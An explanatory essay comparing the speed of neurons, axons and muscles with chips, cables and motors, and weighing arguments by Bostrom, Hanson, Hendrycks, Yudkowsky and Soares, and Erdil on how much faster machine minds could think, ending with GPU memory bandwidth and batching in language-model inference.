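# How much faster than people machines could think and act, and what would follow

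## Neurons, chips, muscles and motors compared

The human brain and the digital computer both process information by passing electrical signals through very large numbers of small parts, but those parts run at very different speeds. A nerve cell, or neuron, rarely sends more than a few hundred electrical pulses a second, while the transistors in a computer chip switch billions of times a second. The gap between muscles and motors is much smaller. A muscle needs tens of milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to start pulling, while an electric motor can respond in a few. Since the 1950s, writers on computing have asked what such figures imply, especially whether a machine with human mental abilities would think at a human pace or thousands or even millions of times faster. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend partly on the answer, and much of the disagreement is about what the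 component figures measure.

### How a neuron fires

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid around it. Other neurons release chemicals onto it at junctions called synapses, and these chemicals push the voltage up or down. If the voltage rises past a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open, positively charged sodium ions rush in, and the voltage shoots upward. Within about a millisecond the sodium channels shut and lock, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage falls back. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential, and it travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon, to further synapses. A given cell's spikes are all about the same size, so a stronger signal mostly means more spikes. The number of spikes per second is the firing rate, measured in hertz (Hz).

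The locked sodium channels limit that rate. For 1 to 2 milliseconds after a spike begins, no stimulus can start another, and until about 3 to 4 milliseconds have passed, only an unusually strong one can. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015), a review by a group that studies the future of AI, calculates maximum firing rates from these recovery periods. A cell that needs 4 milliseconds between spikes can fire at no more than 250 Hz, and one that needs only 1 millisecond at no more than 1,000 Hz.

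### What "200 Hz" means

Writers on machine speed often cite 200 Hz as the peak firing rate of biological neurons, a rounded figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Typical neurons fire far more slowly, and some specialised ones fire much faster.

Recordings from living people show that neurons ordinarily fire at low rates. Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, recorded 1,854 neurons in 28 neurosurgical patients with electrodes in their brains as they navigated a virtual environment. (The count includes some signals that mixed several cells.) The median rate was 2.0 Hz, and the middle half of the neurons fired at 0.8 to 5.0 Hz. Regional medians ranged from 1.5 Hz in the amygdala to 3.4 Hz in the superior temporal gyrus.

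Even these rates may be too high for the brain as a whole, since an electrode cannot detect a cell that stays silent. The older method added to this bias, because experimenters pushed a single metal electrode through the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, until they found an active cell. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* points out that hundreds of neurons lie within range of the tip at any moment, so having to search for an active one means that fast-firing cells are uncommon. Some researchers have suggested that over 90% of cortical neurons are effectively silent.

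An estimate from energy use avoids the electrode problem. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie started from the glucose that the cortex burns, worked out how much of the energy goes to the pumps that restore a neuron's ions after a spike, and divided that by the energy needed for one spike. AI Impacts report his result as about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. The cortex makes up some 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so neurons elsewhere presumably fire more often, and AI Impacts scale the figure up to 0.29 spikes a second for the whole brain. They call the calculation very rough and settle on a range of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second.

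At the other extreme, some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second. They include fast-spiking neurons, a common type of inhibitory cell that keeps the timing of its neighbours precise. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, studied these cells in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They injected increasingly strong currents in half-second steps until the spikes began to fail. Across 92 human cells, the highest rate over a full half-second averaged 338 Hz, with individual cells between 191 and 641 Hz, and the shortest gap between two spikes corresponded on average to 453 Hz. An injected current is not a natural stimulus, but van Beugen, Gao and colleagues (2013), in *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission*, found even faster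 firing in awake rabbits and mice. A touch or other sensory stimulus could set off bursts of tens of spikes at over 800 Hz in the granule cells of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Granule cells make up about half the neurons in the brain, and *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts their spontaneous rate at about 0.5 Hz, less than a thousandth of their rate during these bursts.

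The ratio of chip speed to neuron speed depends on which firing rate is used. For a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, the ratio is ten million at 200 Hz, a billion at the 2 Hz median, and a little over four million at 453 Hz. The peak rate seems fairer for comparing speed, because an average rate reflects how often a cell has a signal to send and how much energy the brain has available to send it. A neuron that fires once in ten seconds may still respond to its input within milliseconds.

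A neuron's peak firing rate also doesn't fully describe its timing. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* (Keine and Englitz, 2025) reviews the circuits that locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. These circuits detect differences as small as 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), although the spikes that carry the information are 200 to 500 microseconds wide. They rely on cells with very fast membranes, which respond most strongly when spikes from both sides arrive together.

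### Axons, wires and clock cycles

Spikes travel slowly because the axon has to regenerate them along the way. The fastest axons are thick and sheathed in myelin, a fatty insulator that lets the signal jump between gaps in the sheath, and they carry spikes at no more than about 120 metres a second. Thin axons without myelin carry them at about one metre a second. A signal in copper cable or optical fibre travels at roughly 200 million metres a second, which is about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum and well over a million times faster than in the fastest axon. Over one metre, a signal takes about 8 milliseconds in the fastest axon and about 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in fibre.

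A processor works in steps timed by the ticks of an oscillator. At each tick, small storage cells capture the results from one set of logic circuits and pass them to the next. The interval between ticks is a clock cycle, and the number of cycles per second is the clock speed. At 2 gigahertz (GHz), or 2 billion cycles a second, a cycle lasts half a nanosecond. Each cycle must be long enough for a signal to get through the longest chain of transistors between two storage cells, so the clock runs slower than a single transistor can switch.

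A chip seldom completes a useful piece of work in one clock cycle. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, runs at up to 1.41 GHz. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives about 30 cycles for the chip to reach its nearest shared memory and 200 to 350 cycles for the next level out. At 1.41 GHz, those delays are roughly 20 nanoseconds and 140 to 250 nanoseconds.

These waits are examples of latency, the delay between an input and the response to it. Throughput is the total work done per second, counting everything that happens in parallel, and it can rise while latency stays the same. Suppose a bakery needs three hours to turn flour into a loaf. If the owner buys nine more ovens and hires the staff to fill them, the bakery produces ten times as much bread a day, but a customer who orders a fresh loaf still waits three hours. The ovens work in parallel, but they can't shorten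 the wait because kneading, rising and baking are serial steps, each of which must finish before the next can begin.

The brain does an enormous amount of processing in parallel, and each eye has something like 100 million light receptors working at once, but a person's deliberate output is slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) illustrates this with Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can separate about a million possibilities, so if the guesser routinely wins, the first player must be choosing from about a million items in the few seconds allowed. That is 20 bits (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) in a few seconds, or at most 10 bits a second.

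A single task can involve both kinds of work. *Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures* (van Valkenhoef, Schuman and Walther, 2023) reports an experiment in which 94 people searched for a small smiley face in squares of scrambled black and white dots, ranging from 20 to 565 dots a side. A purely parallel search would take the same time at every size, while a dot-by-dot search would take time proportional to the area. People fell in between, sometimes seeing the face at once and sometimes having to scan. A simulated network that checked everything within a small window at once, then moved the window across the picture, came close to their results.

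### From eye to moving hand

A person takes about 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and this delay is the sum of several stages. The values below are round textbook figures for a simple, expected signal. They vary with the person and the brightness of the light, and the boundaries between stages are not sharp.

| Stage | In a person | Rough time | In a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
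| Sensing | The retina turns light into nerve signals | 30 ms | A camera captures and reads out an image |
| Conduction inward | Spikes travel from the eye to the visual cortex | 20 ms | Data travel along a cable |
| Processing | The brain registers the light and selects the movement | 80 ms | A computer interprets the image and chooses a command |
| Conduction outward | Spikes travel through the spinal cord to the hand | 20 ms | The command travels to the motor's drive circuit |
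| Movement | The muscle builds up force and the finger starts to move | 50 ms | The motor builds up force and the joint starts to move |

Conduction takes up only a fifth of the 200-millisecond reaction time, so nerves as fast as optical fibre would cut the total to about 160 milliseconds. The sensing stage is slow because the receptors in the eye rely on a chain of chemical reactions. People react some tens of milliseconds sooner to a sound, which the ear converts mechanically. If each neuron needs 5 to 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs and fire, the 80 milliseconds of processing leaves time for only about eight to sixteen neurons to fire one after another, so the brain must do this processing mostly in parallel.

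Harder tasks lengthen the processing stage and leave the others largely unchanged, so psychologists can isolate processing time by subtraction. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues also timed people on an easy version of the search, in which the face had a different colour from the background and stood out immediately, and subtracted that time from the time for the real search.

An actuator is the part at the end of the chain that turns energy into motion, such as a muscle, an electric motor, or a hydraulic cylinder, which moves when a pump forces fluid into it. A robot's end-to-end latency is the delay between an event reaching its sensors and the start of its movement. Engineers who build table tennis robots have to keep it very short. The human figure of 200 milliseconds measures nearly the same thing, so it is a better basis for comparing people with robots than the rate of any single component.

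### The comparison from von Neumann to Bostrom

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, compared neurons with electronic components in *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958, a year after his death. He anticipated both sides of the later dispute. He judged the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day to be some ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than neurons. But he also saw that the brain had far more components, each using much less energy, and he expected large natural systems to work mainly in parallel and large artificial ones mainly in series.

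Forty years later, attention had moved from speed to total capacity. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom treated his total as close to an upper bound and also cited an estimate of 10¹⁴ by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated how much computing a robot needs to detect edges as the retina does and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

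Bostrom meant 100 Hz as an average, and the recordings described above make it look about fifty times too high. Using 2 Hz in the same multiplication gives 5 × 10¹⁵, which closes much of the gap with Moravec's estimate. A later investigation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, drew on more than 30 experts and four methods of estimation. It concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. All these totals measure throughput, so a computer that reached any of them could still take longer than a person over each thought, or far less time.

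Writers since then have drawn three conclusions. Bostrom's 2014 book and others like it argue that electronic components are so much faster than neurons that a machine mind could think thousands or millions of times faster than a human one. Critiques such as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reply that a step of thought takes a great many cycles, so component speed is a poor guide to the speed of the whole system. Other writers, including Kevin Kelly, look at limits outside the machine. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes Kelly as arguing that faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes.

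## The case that machines could think and act far faster than people

The best-known argument that machines could think far faster than people is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He lists ten advantages that digital minds should have over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Two of the ten are how fast the parts of a mind operate and how fast they can send signals to one another.

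### Slow parts and serial steps

Bostrom starts from the fact that a 2 GHz processor runs at ten million times the frequency of a neuron that fires at 200 Hz. He then considers what such slow parts prevent a brain from doing, rather than concluding directly that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. The brain processes information in parallel, but this doesn't speed up a task whose many steps must be done one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second uses not much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen.

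The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had argued for such a limit in the early 1980s. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) explain the reasoning behind this "hundred-step rule" in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds for each basic computing step. At 5 milliseconds a step, that leaves time for 100 steps in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general.

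Feldman's group wanted to use the rule to test theories of the mind. A theory of vision that needs ten thousand steps in a row can't describe how people see, however well it works on a computer. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart applies the same test to retrieving memories and understanding sentences, which also take about a second, and concludes that the brain must do them with very many elements working in parallel. The rule covers only quick tasks. A person who spends a minute on a long division has time for about 12,000 neural steps in a row, while a 2 GHz processor completes 12,000 clock cycles in 6 microseconds.

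If the brain gets from a picture to its name in a hundred steps, as the hundred-step rule suggests, a machine that copied the brain's method would also need only about a hundred steps in a row. Even if each step took 10,000 clock cycles, a 2 GHz machine would finish in half a millisecond, a thousandth of the human time. The difficulty is building a machine that can carry out each step in parallel, as the brain does. Feldman and colleagues noted that electronic switches were already a million times faster than neurons, but considered the wiring a much more serious problem. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, whereas on the conventional chips of 1987 it was unusual for one element to feed as many as six.

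Bostrom's next premise is that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. For example, a program might predict how several planets move under one another's gravity. It calculates the pulls, moves each planet a short way, and then recalculates the pulls from the new positions. A second computer can't start on step 1,000 early, because it needs the positions from step 999. A million serial operations would take 83 minutes at one every 5 milliseconds, but half a millisecond at one per clock cycle on a 2 GHz processor.

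Bostrom concludes from these premises that a digital mind would gain most where the brain is weakest, because it could add fast serial processing to the brain's talent for parallel pattern-matching. People can already use computers for fast serial processing, but they have to operate them from outside, and their deliberate output is at most about 10 bits a second. A mind with both abilities built together might run a million-step calculation in the middle of a thought, as easily as a person recalls a name. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much this would add to the mind's abilities, and any figure would be a guess.

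### Signal speed and the size of a mind

Bostrom's second speed advantage concerns how large a mind can be. A brain whose parts are too far apart can't work as one unit, because signals take too long to travel between them. He sets the limit at a 10-millisecond round trip between any two parts and calculates the largest volume a brain could have.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves 5 milliseconds for each leg. In that time a signal in the fastest axons, at 120 metres a second, travels 0.6 metres, so the brain can be no more than 0.6 metres across. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of π/6 × 0.6³, or 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, roughly the size of a dwarf planet and eighteen orders of magnitude larger. (The reprint by AI Impacts garbles both exponents, so the volumes appear as "0.113" and "6.1×10173".)

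The electronic figure doesn't quite match the full speed of light, which is the signal speed Bostrom quotes. A sphere of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres is about 1,050 kilometres across, and a signal that crosses it in 5 milliseconds travels at 210 million metres a second, or 0.7 times the speed of light. That is close to the speed of signals in real cables and fibres. At the full speed of light, the volume would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. This is three times as large, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

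The biological limit would allow a brain wired entirely with the fastest axons to be far larger than ours. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, just over 1% of the 0.11 cubic metres allowed. But in a thin axon without myelin, a spike covers only 5 millimetres in the time available. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they take up room and push everything else further apart.

A machine can't have the full advantages of both size and speed, because both come from the same fast signals. If a mind runs 10,000 times faster than a human one, a signal's round trip between its parts should take one microsecond instead of 10 milliseconds. That limits the machine to about 105 metres across, the size of a large building. At a speedup of a million, the limit is about one metre. A mind the size of a dwarf planet could contain a vast number of parts, but as a single unit it would think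 no faster than a person by this measure.

### Minds that do the same work sooner

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He contrasts it with collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller minds that work together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his chapter, explains why the fast mind generally has the advantage. A group has to divide its task into parts that people can do at the same time, and it loses time to communication. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. According to the guide, the varied knowledge and approaches that a group brings to a problem might be an exception, though a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

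The simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An engineer would scan the brain, reproduce its cells and connections in software, and run the result. A speedup has a clear meaning here because the emulation would go through the same thoughts as the original in less time. Nobody would have to invent a new kind of intelligence or decide how to compare it with a person's.

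Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's examples of what an emulation could do at two speeds. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The table gives the arithmetic and includes a speedup of 1,000 for comparison.

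| | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a book that takes a person 8 hours | 29 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Thinking time gained in one second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| Thinking time gained in an 8-hour working day | 11 months | 9 years | 913 years |
| Thinking time gained in 24 hours | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,740 years |

Bostrom's examples are sound. A four-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed amounts to 4.6 years, about as long as many doctorates take. A thesis written in that afternoon would have to rely only on reading and thought, however, because experiments would still run at their usual pace. The 913 years in a working day are calendar years, which include nights and weekends, so the emulation could rest as much as people usually do and still do nearly a millennium's work.

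In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out in detail how a society of emulations, or "ems", might operate. He pays more attention than Bostrom to what speed would cost. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. On that assumption, one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much per day as 1,000 ems at human speed and does the same amount of thinking, but it finishes 1,000 times sooner when the steps of a job must be done in order. Hanson expects about 1,000 times human speed to be typical, with managers and programmers among the faster workers.

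The faster a digital mind thinks, the slower its computers seem to it, so very fast minds would lose part of the advantage that Bostrom saw in serial processing. If an emulation runs at a million times human speed and uses an ordinary 2 GHz processor as a tool, the processor completes only 2,000 clock cycles for each second the emulation experiences. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, could do about 5,000 additions a second, so the emulation would find the modern chip slower than ENIAC seemed to its operators. Hanson expects this limit to push emulations towards parallel software and away from inherently serial programs.

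### From component speed to thinking speed

The arithmetic above assumes a speedup factor. The estimate of that factor depends on how many hardware steps a machine would need to do the work of one neural event, and writers who argue that machines could think much faster than people allow for very different numbers of steps.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety writes that microprocessors are a million to a billion times faster than neurons. He reasons that, all else being equal, AIs could think faster than people by the same factor, and he takes a million as the conservative figure. An AI would then have the equivalent of 11 days for every second of a conversation, and he thinks a person would have almost no chance of beating it at the board game Go or in a high-stakes negotiation. But the argument depends mostly on all else being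 equal. While a million is a conservative ratio of component speeds, whether it is also a conservative ratio of thinking speeds depends on how many cycles a thought takes, and Hendrycks gives no figure for that.

Hendrycks's second argument relies less on the ratio. AIs can take a long time to reach human level at a task, but then they tend to pass people quickly, as they did in Go. Speed may be part of the reason, but Hendrycks also credits memory and focus, so the example doesn't show how much speed contributes.

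Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do include an allowance. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of superhuman AI. In the online supplement, If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* suggests that even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation takes a transistor that switches a billion times a second and a neuron that fires a hundred times a second:

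1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

Bostrom's figures of 2 GHz and 200 Hz give the same result. The supplement puts the maximum firing rate of even the fastest neurons at a hundred spikes a second, which is too low. Wang and colleagues measured 453 Hz in human fast-spiking cells. With that rate and a 2 GHz clock, the speedup would still be about 4,400. The number of transistor operations allowed for each neural event matters much more. If one event took a million operations in a row, the speedup would be only 10.

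Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they consider a thousand transistor changes in series a generous allowance for each neuron spike. They begin with a deliberately crude model in which each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits work out which neurons fire next. Such a device could run at the full speed of its transistors, but it probably wouldn't think as a brain does, since real spikes vary in shape and fixed circuits can't learn. So they suppose instead that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and have to change a thousand times, one after another, for each spike. They present the result as a statement about what physics allows, not as a prediction of the computation needed to simulate a neuron down to its chemicals. The thousand changes cover the information that a spike carries but not the work of deciding whether to fire. In If Anyone Builds It, they expect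 that this work also needs no more than about a thousand steps in series.

That last expectation depends on the difference between the total number of operations and the number that must happen in a row. To add up a neuron's 5,000 inputs, a circuit needs 4,999 additions. It can do 2,500 of these at once by adding the inputs in pairs, then add the 2,500 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after 13 rounds. If each addition takes a few dozen transistor switches in a row, the whole sum takes a few hundred, well within a thousand. A real neuron does more than add, because its voltage changes over time and its branches can process signals of their own. Even so, with enough hardware working in parallel, a very large number of operations can fit into a short sequence of steps.

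But the hardware would be enormous. Bostrom's older figures of 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each imply 5 × 10¹⁴ inputs, and a large AI chip has on the order of 10¹¹ transistors. Even at one transistor per input, a circuit for the whole brain would fill thousands of chips, and an adding circuit takes many transistors. If the machine filled a hall 100 metres long, a signal would take about a microsecond to cross the hall and return. That delay would limit the speedup to roughly 10,000, so a speedup of a million would require a machine about a hundred times shorter.

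Hanson reaches a higher figure in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, partly because he starts from faster electronics. Circuit boards carry signals at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster than human nerve fibres do. If signal delay were the only limit, a brain-sized emulation could run faster than a brain by the same ratio, and a smaller one could run faster still. For computation, he takes 20 milliseconds as the least time in which a neuron usually reacts. The fastest known electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. If a parallel program needs 10,000 of these circuit cycles to compute one neuron's firing, the emulation runs a million times faster than a brain.

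Commercial processors run far slower than that. At 2 GHz, Hanson's allowance of 10,000 cycles takes 5 microseconds, 4,000 times shorter than a neuron's 20 milliseconds, so an ordinary chip would give a speedup of 4,000. He says the higher figure depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough to make the fastest circuits economical. Where they aren't, the highest affordable speed could be lower.

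| Source | Ratio of component speeds | Hardware steps allowed per neural event | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 1 million to 1 billion | No separate allowance | 1 million |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| *Scales* | 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 million |

The ratios in the table come from physical measurements, and nobody seriously disputes that electronic parts are millions of times faster than neurons. The allowances are conjectures, because no one has emulated a human brain and so no one knows how much detail an emulation would need. Neuroscientists don't even agree on how much computation a single neuron does. Ege Erdil objects to this part of the argument, saying that a step of thought takes vastly more cycles than the component figures suggest. Still, the allowance has to be very large to remove the advantage altogether. If the component ratio is ten million,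 a machine slows to human speed only if doing the work of one neural event takes ten million hardware steps in a row.

### Acting in a slow world

The outside world would seem slow to a fast mind. Bostrom imagines an emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed and watches a friend drop a teacup. It sees the cup drift down for several hours, and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a slight exaggeration, because a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about 75 minutes at that speed.

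A body of ordinary size would also seem slow to a fast mind. If a person's arm takes half a second to reach for a cup, the same movement would feel like 83 minutes to an emulation controlling that arm. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thought that a fast mind might partly cope by having a very small body or living in a virtual world.

The virtual option is the simpler of the two. Mathematics, programming, design and writing need little from the physical world, and a simulated office can run at the same speed as its occupants. Hanson expects most ems to work and spend their leisure in virtual reality, where they can meet without moving their hardware. But he calculates that ems at 1,000 times human speed would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally. This figure follows if a person takes 100 milliseconds to react. An em would react in a thousandth of that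 time, or 0.1 milliseconds, during which light travels 30 kilometres, or 15 kilometres each way. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres.

A fast mind that needs to handle physical objects has a reason to prefer short limbs, because a short limb can move back and forth more times per second than a long one with the same proportions.

- The force of a muscle depends on the area of its cross-section, so force is proportional to L².
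- The mass of the limb depends on its volume, so mass is proportional to L³.
- Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it is proportional to L² ÷ L³, or 1/L.
- To swing through a given angle, the tip of the limb has to travel a distance proportional to L.
- From rest, the time to cover a distance d at acceleration a is √(2d/a). Since d is proportional to L and a to 1/L, the time is proportional to √(L × L), which is L.

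A limb one-tenth as long therefore completes the same swing in one-tenth of the time. Flying animals show the same tendency. A swan beats its wings a few times a second, a hummingbird about fifty times and a mosquito several hundred times, although their wings and muscles also differ in design. The rule assumes that small actuators exert as much force per unit of cross-section as large ones. That is roughly true of muscle, but electromagnetic motors generally exert less as they shrink.

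Hanson applies the rule to whole bodies. He proposes that a faster em needs a proportionally smaller body for it to feel natural to control, and gives a height of one millimetre for an em at 1,000 times human speed. Exact scaling from a person 1.7 metres tall gives 1.7 millimetres, so his figure is rounded. If a person can swing a 0.7-metre arm through a quarter turn in 0.2 seconds, a 0.7-millimetre arm on such a body would take 0.2 milliseconds, which would feel like 0.2 seconds to the em.

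Gravity would seem much weaker to the tiny em, as Hanson notes. A person falls their own height in about 0.6 seconds. The em would fall its own height in 19 milliseconds, which it would experience as 19 seconds. Hanson adds that winds would seem stronger. The push of the wind depends on the body's area, which shrinks with the square of its height, while weight shrinks with the cube. For an em a thousandth of human height, the wind's push would be a thousand times greater relative to its weight.

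These effects follow from ordinary mechanics if we grant the scaling assumptions, but it is a conjecture that anyone could build a millimetre-high body with joints, muscles and senses as good as a person's. The em's computer wouldn't have to fit inside, since it could control the body by radio from nearby if the signals arrived quickly enough. But the body can be matched to the mind only up to a point, because it must shrink as the mind speeds up. At 10,000 times human speed it would be 0.17 millimetres tall, and at a million times it would be 1.7 micrometres, the size of a bacterium.

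Small limbs also can't speed up every physical task. Their force is proportional to L², so an arm a thousandth as long pulls with a millionth of the force. A million such arms could match the pull of one full-sized arm with a thousandth of its mass. But their tips would move no faster than the large arm's, because distance and time both shrink in proportion to L. Small limbs can therefore assemble or adjust small objects very quickly, but they can't carry a brick across a room faster than a person can. If the trip takes 10 seconds, it would feel like nearly three hours to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson expects ems at that speed to make most goods close to where they use them, because transport across a city would seem so slow, and to have very little interest in space travel.

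## The case that component speed is a poor guide to thinking speed

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, posted *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2024. He looked at the steps that working AI systems take instead of guessing how many hardware steps would do the work of one neural event, and concluded that the AI models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

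### From clock cycles to words

Erdil's example is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model has many layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For each layer, the chip multiplies the incoming numbers by the layer's weights (the values the model learned in training) and adds up the products, an operation called matrix multiplication. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and ordinary text generation needs one per token.

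Most models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), such as Nvidia's A100. Because of the A100's waits for memory, and further delays in starting each operation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles. One that keeps most of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* assumes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, which must happen in order:

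200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At 20 milliseconds a token, the model generates 50 tokens, or nearly 40 words, a second. Erdil describes this as not too far from human reading speed, but a person reads about four words a second, roughly a tenth as fast.

A matrix multiplication is probably the closest thing in a language model to one round of neural firing, because all the units of a layer combine their inputs at once. Erdil's figure of 100 microseconds for this step amounts to 141,000 clock cycles, while *If Anyone Builds It* allowed 1,000 hardware steps for a neural event and Hanson allowed 10,000. If a neuron takes 5 milliseconds for a step, the machine is 50 times faster per step, far less than ten million times.

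One participant in the discussion under the essay objected that Erdil was stricter with the chip than with the brain, since neither a single clock cycle nor a single spike does any useful thinking. The objection is fair, and it leaves the machine with some advantage. By the hundred-step rule, a person needs half a second to name a picture, 25 times as long as Erdil's forward pass. Erdil wrote in the same discussion that he thinks AIs can think faster than people, but he rejects the ratio of clock speed to firing rate as a reason to believe it.

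### Total arithmetic

Erdil proposes comparing minds by the total number of arithmetic operations they do. He estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁵ a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100 chip. A leading model in early 2024 needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations to produce each token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second therefore does 20 to 200 times less arithmetic than a brain. All human brains together do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, and Erdil would consider AI cognition faster than human cognition, in one important sense, if all the world's AIs together did orders of magnitude more.

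Erdil prefers this measure because speed means little without quality. A program can produce random tokens almost instantly, and a small model writes faster than a large one. GPT-4 took longer over each token than GPT-3.5, but he thinks it was the faster thinker on any task of some difficulty. A machine can also match people's quality while still being slower than they are, as happened in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but it needed a supercomputer. On ordinary hardware, the chess programs of the day could match the best players only when given far more time per move.

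Other participants raised two problems with the measure. First, a chip's operations per second count the results it delivers, whereas the brain's figure estimates its internal activity. A different program might reach the same thoughts with far less arithmetic. Second, total arithmetic is a measure of throughput, which doesn't determine how soon a machine could finish a long chain of thought. On Erdil's figures, a million H100s do as much arithmetic as a million people, whether they run a million minds at human speed or one mind a million times faster.

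### Waiting for memory

When a GPU works on a single request, it spends most of its time waiting for data. The fast memory next to the arithmetic units of an H100 holds about 50 megabytes, and the weights of a large model take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The chip therefore keeps the weights in a larger, slower memory and reads them again for every token. The rate at which it can read them is its memory bandwidth. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the resulting limit for a single chip:

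time per token ≥ bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 70 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. The chip has to read all of them to write each token. Nvidia's H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so this takes 21 milliseconds and limits the chip to 47 tokens a second. The newer B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to 114. Each token also requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. An H100 can do these in 0.07 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

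The operator can fill that idle time with other people's requests. Once the chip has read a block of weights, it can apply them to hundreds of requests before it reads the next block. This is called batching, and the table shows its effect in the H100 example.

| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Speed of each line of text | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 47 tokens/s | 47 tokens/s |
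| 100 | 21 ms | 47 tokens/s | 4,700 tokens/s |
| 300 | 21 ms | 47 tokens/s | 14,000 tokens/s |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 tokens/s | 14,000 tokens/s |

Throughput rises three-hundredfold while each request runs at the same speed as before. At about 300 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights (*How fast can an LLM go?* puts the threshold at 295), and beyond that a bigger batch slows every request without raising throughput. The table leaves out the time the chip spends, for every token, reading a stored record of each conversation, which requests can't share. For the model Mistral Large 2, the record of a 100,000-token conversation takes up 36 gigabytes and the weights take up 244, so with seven or more such requests the chip spends longer reading conversations than reading weights.

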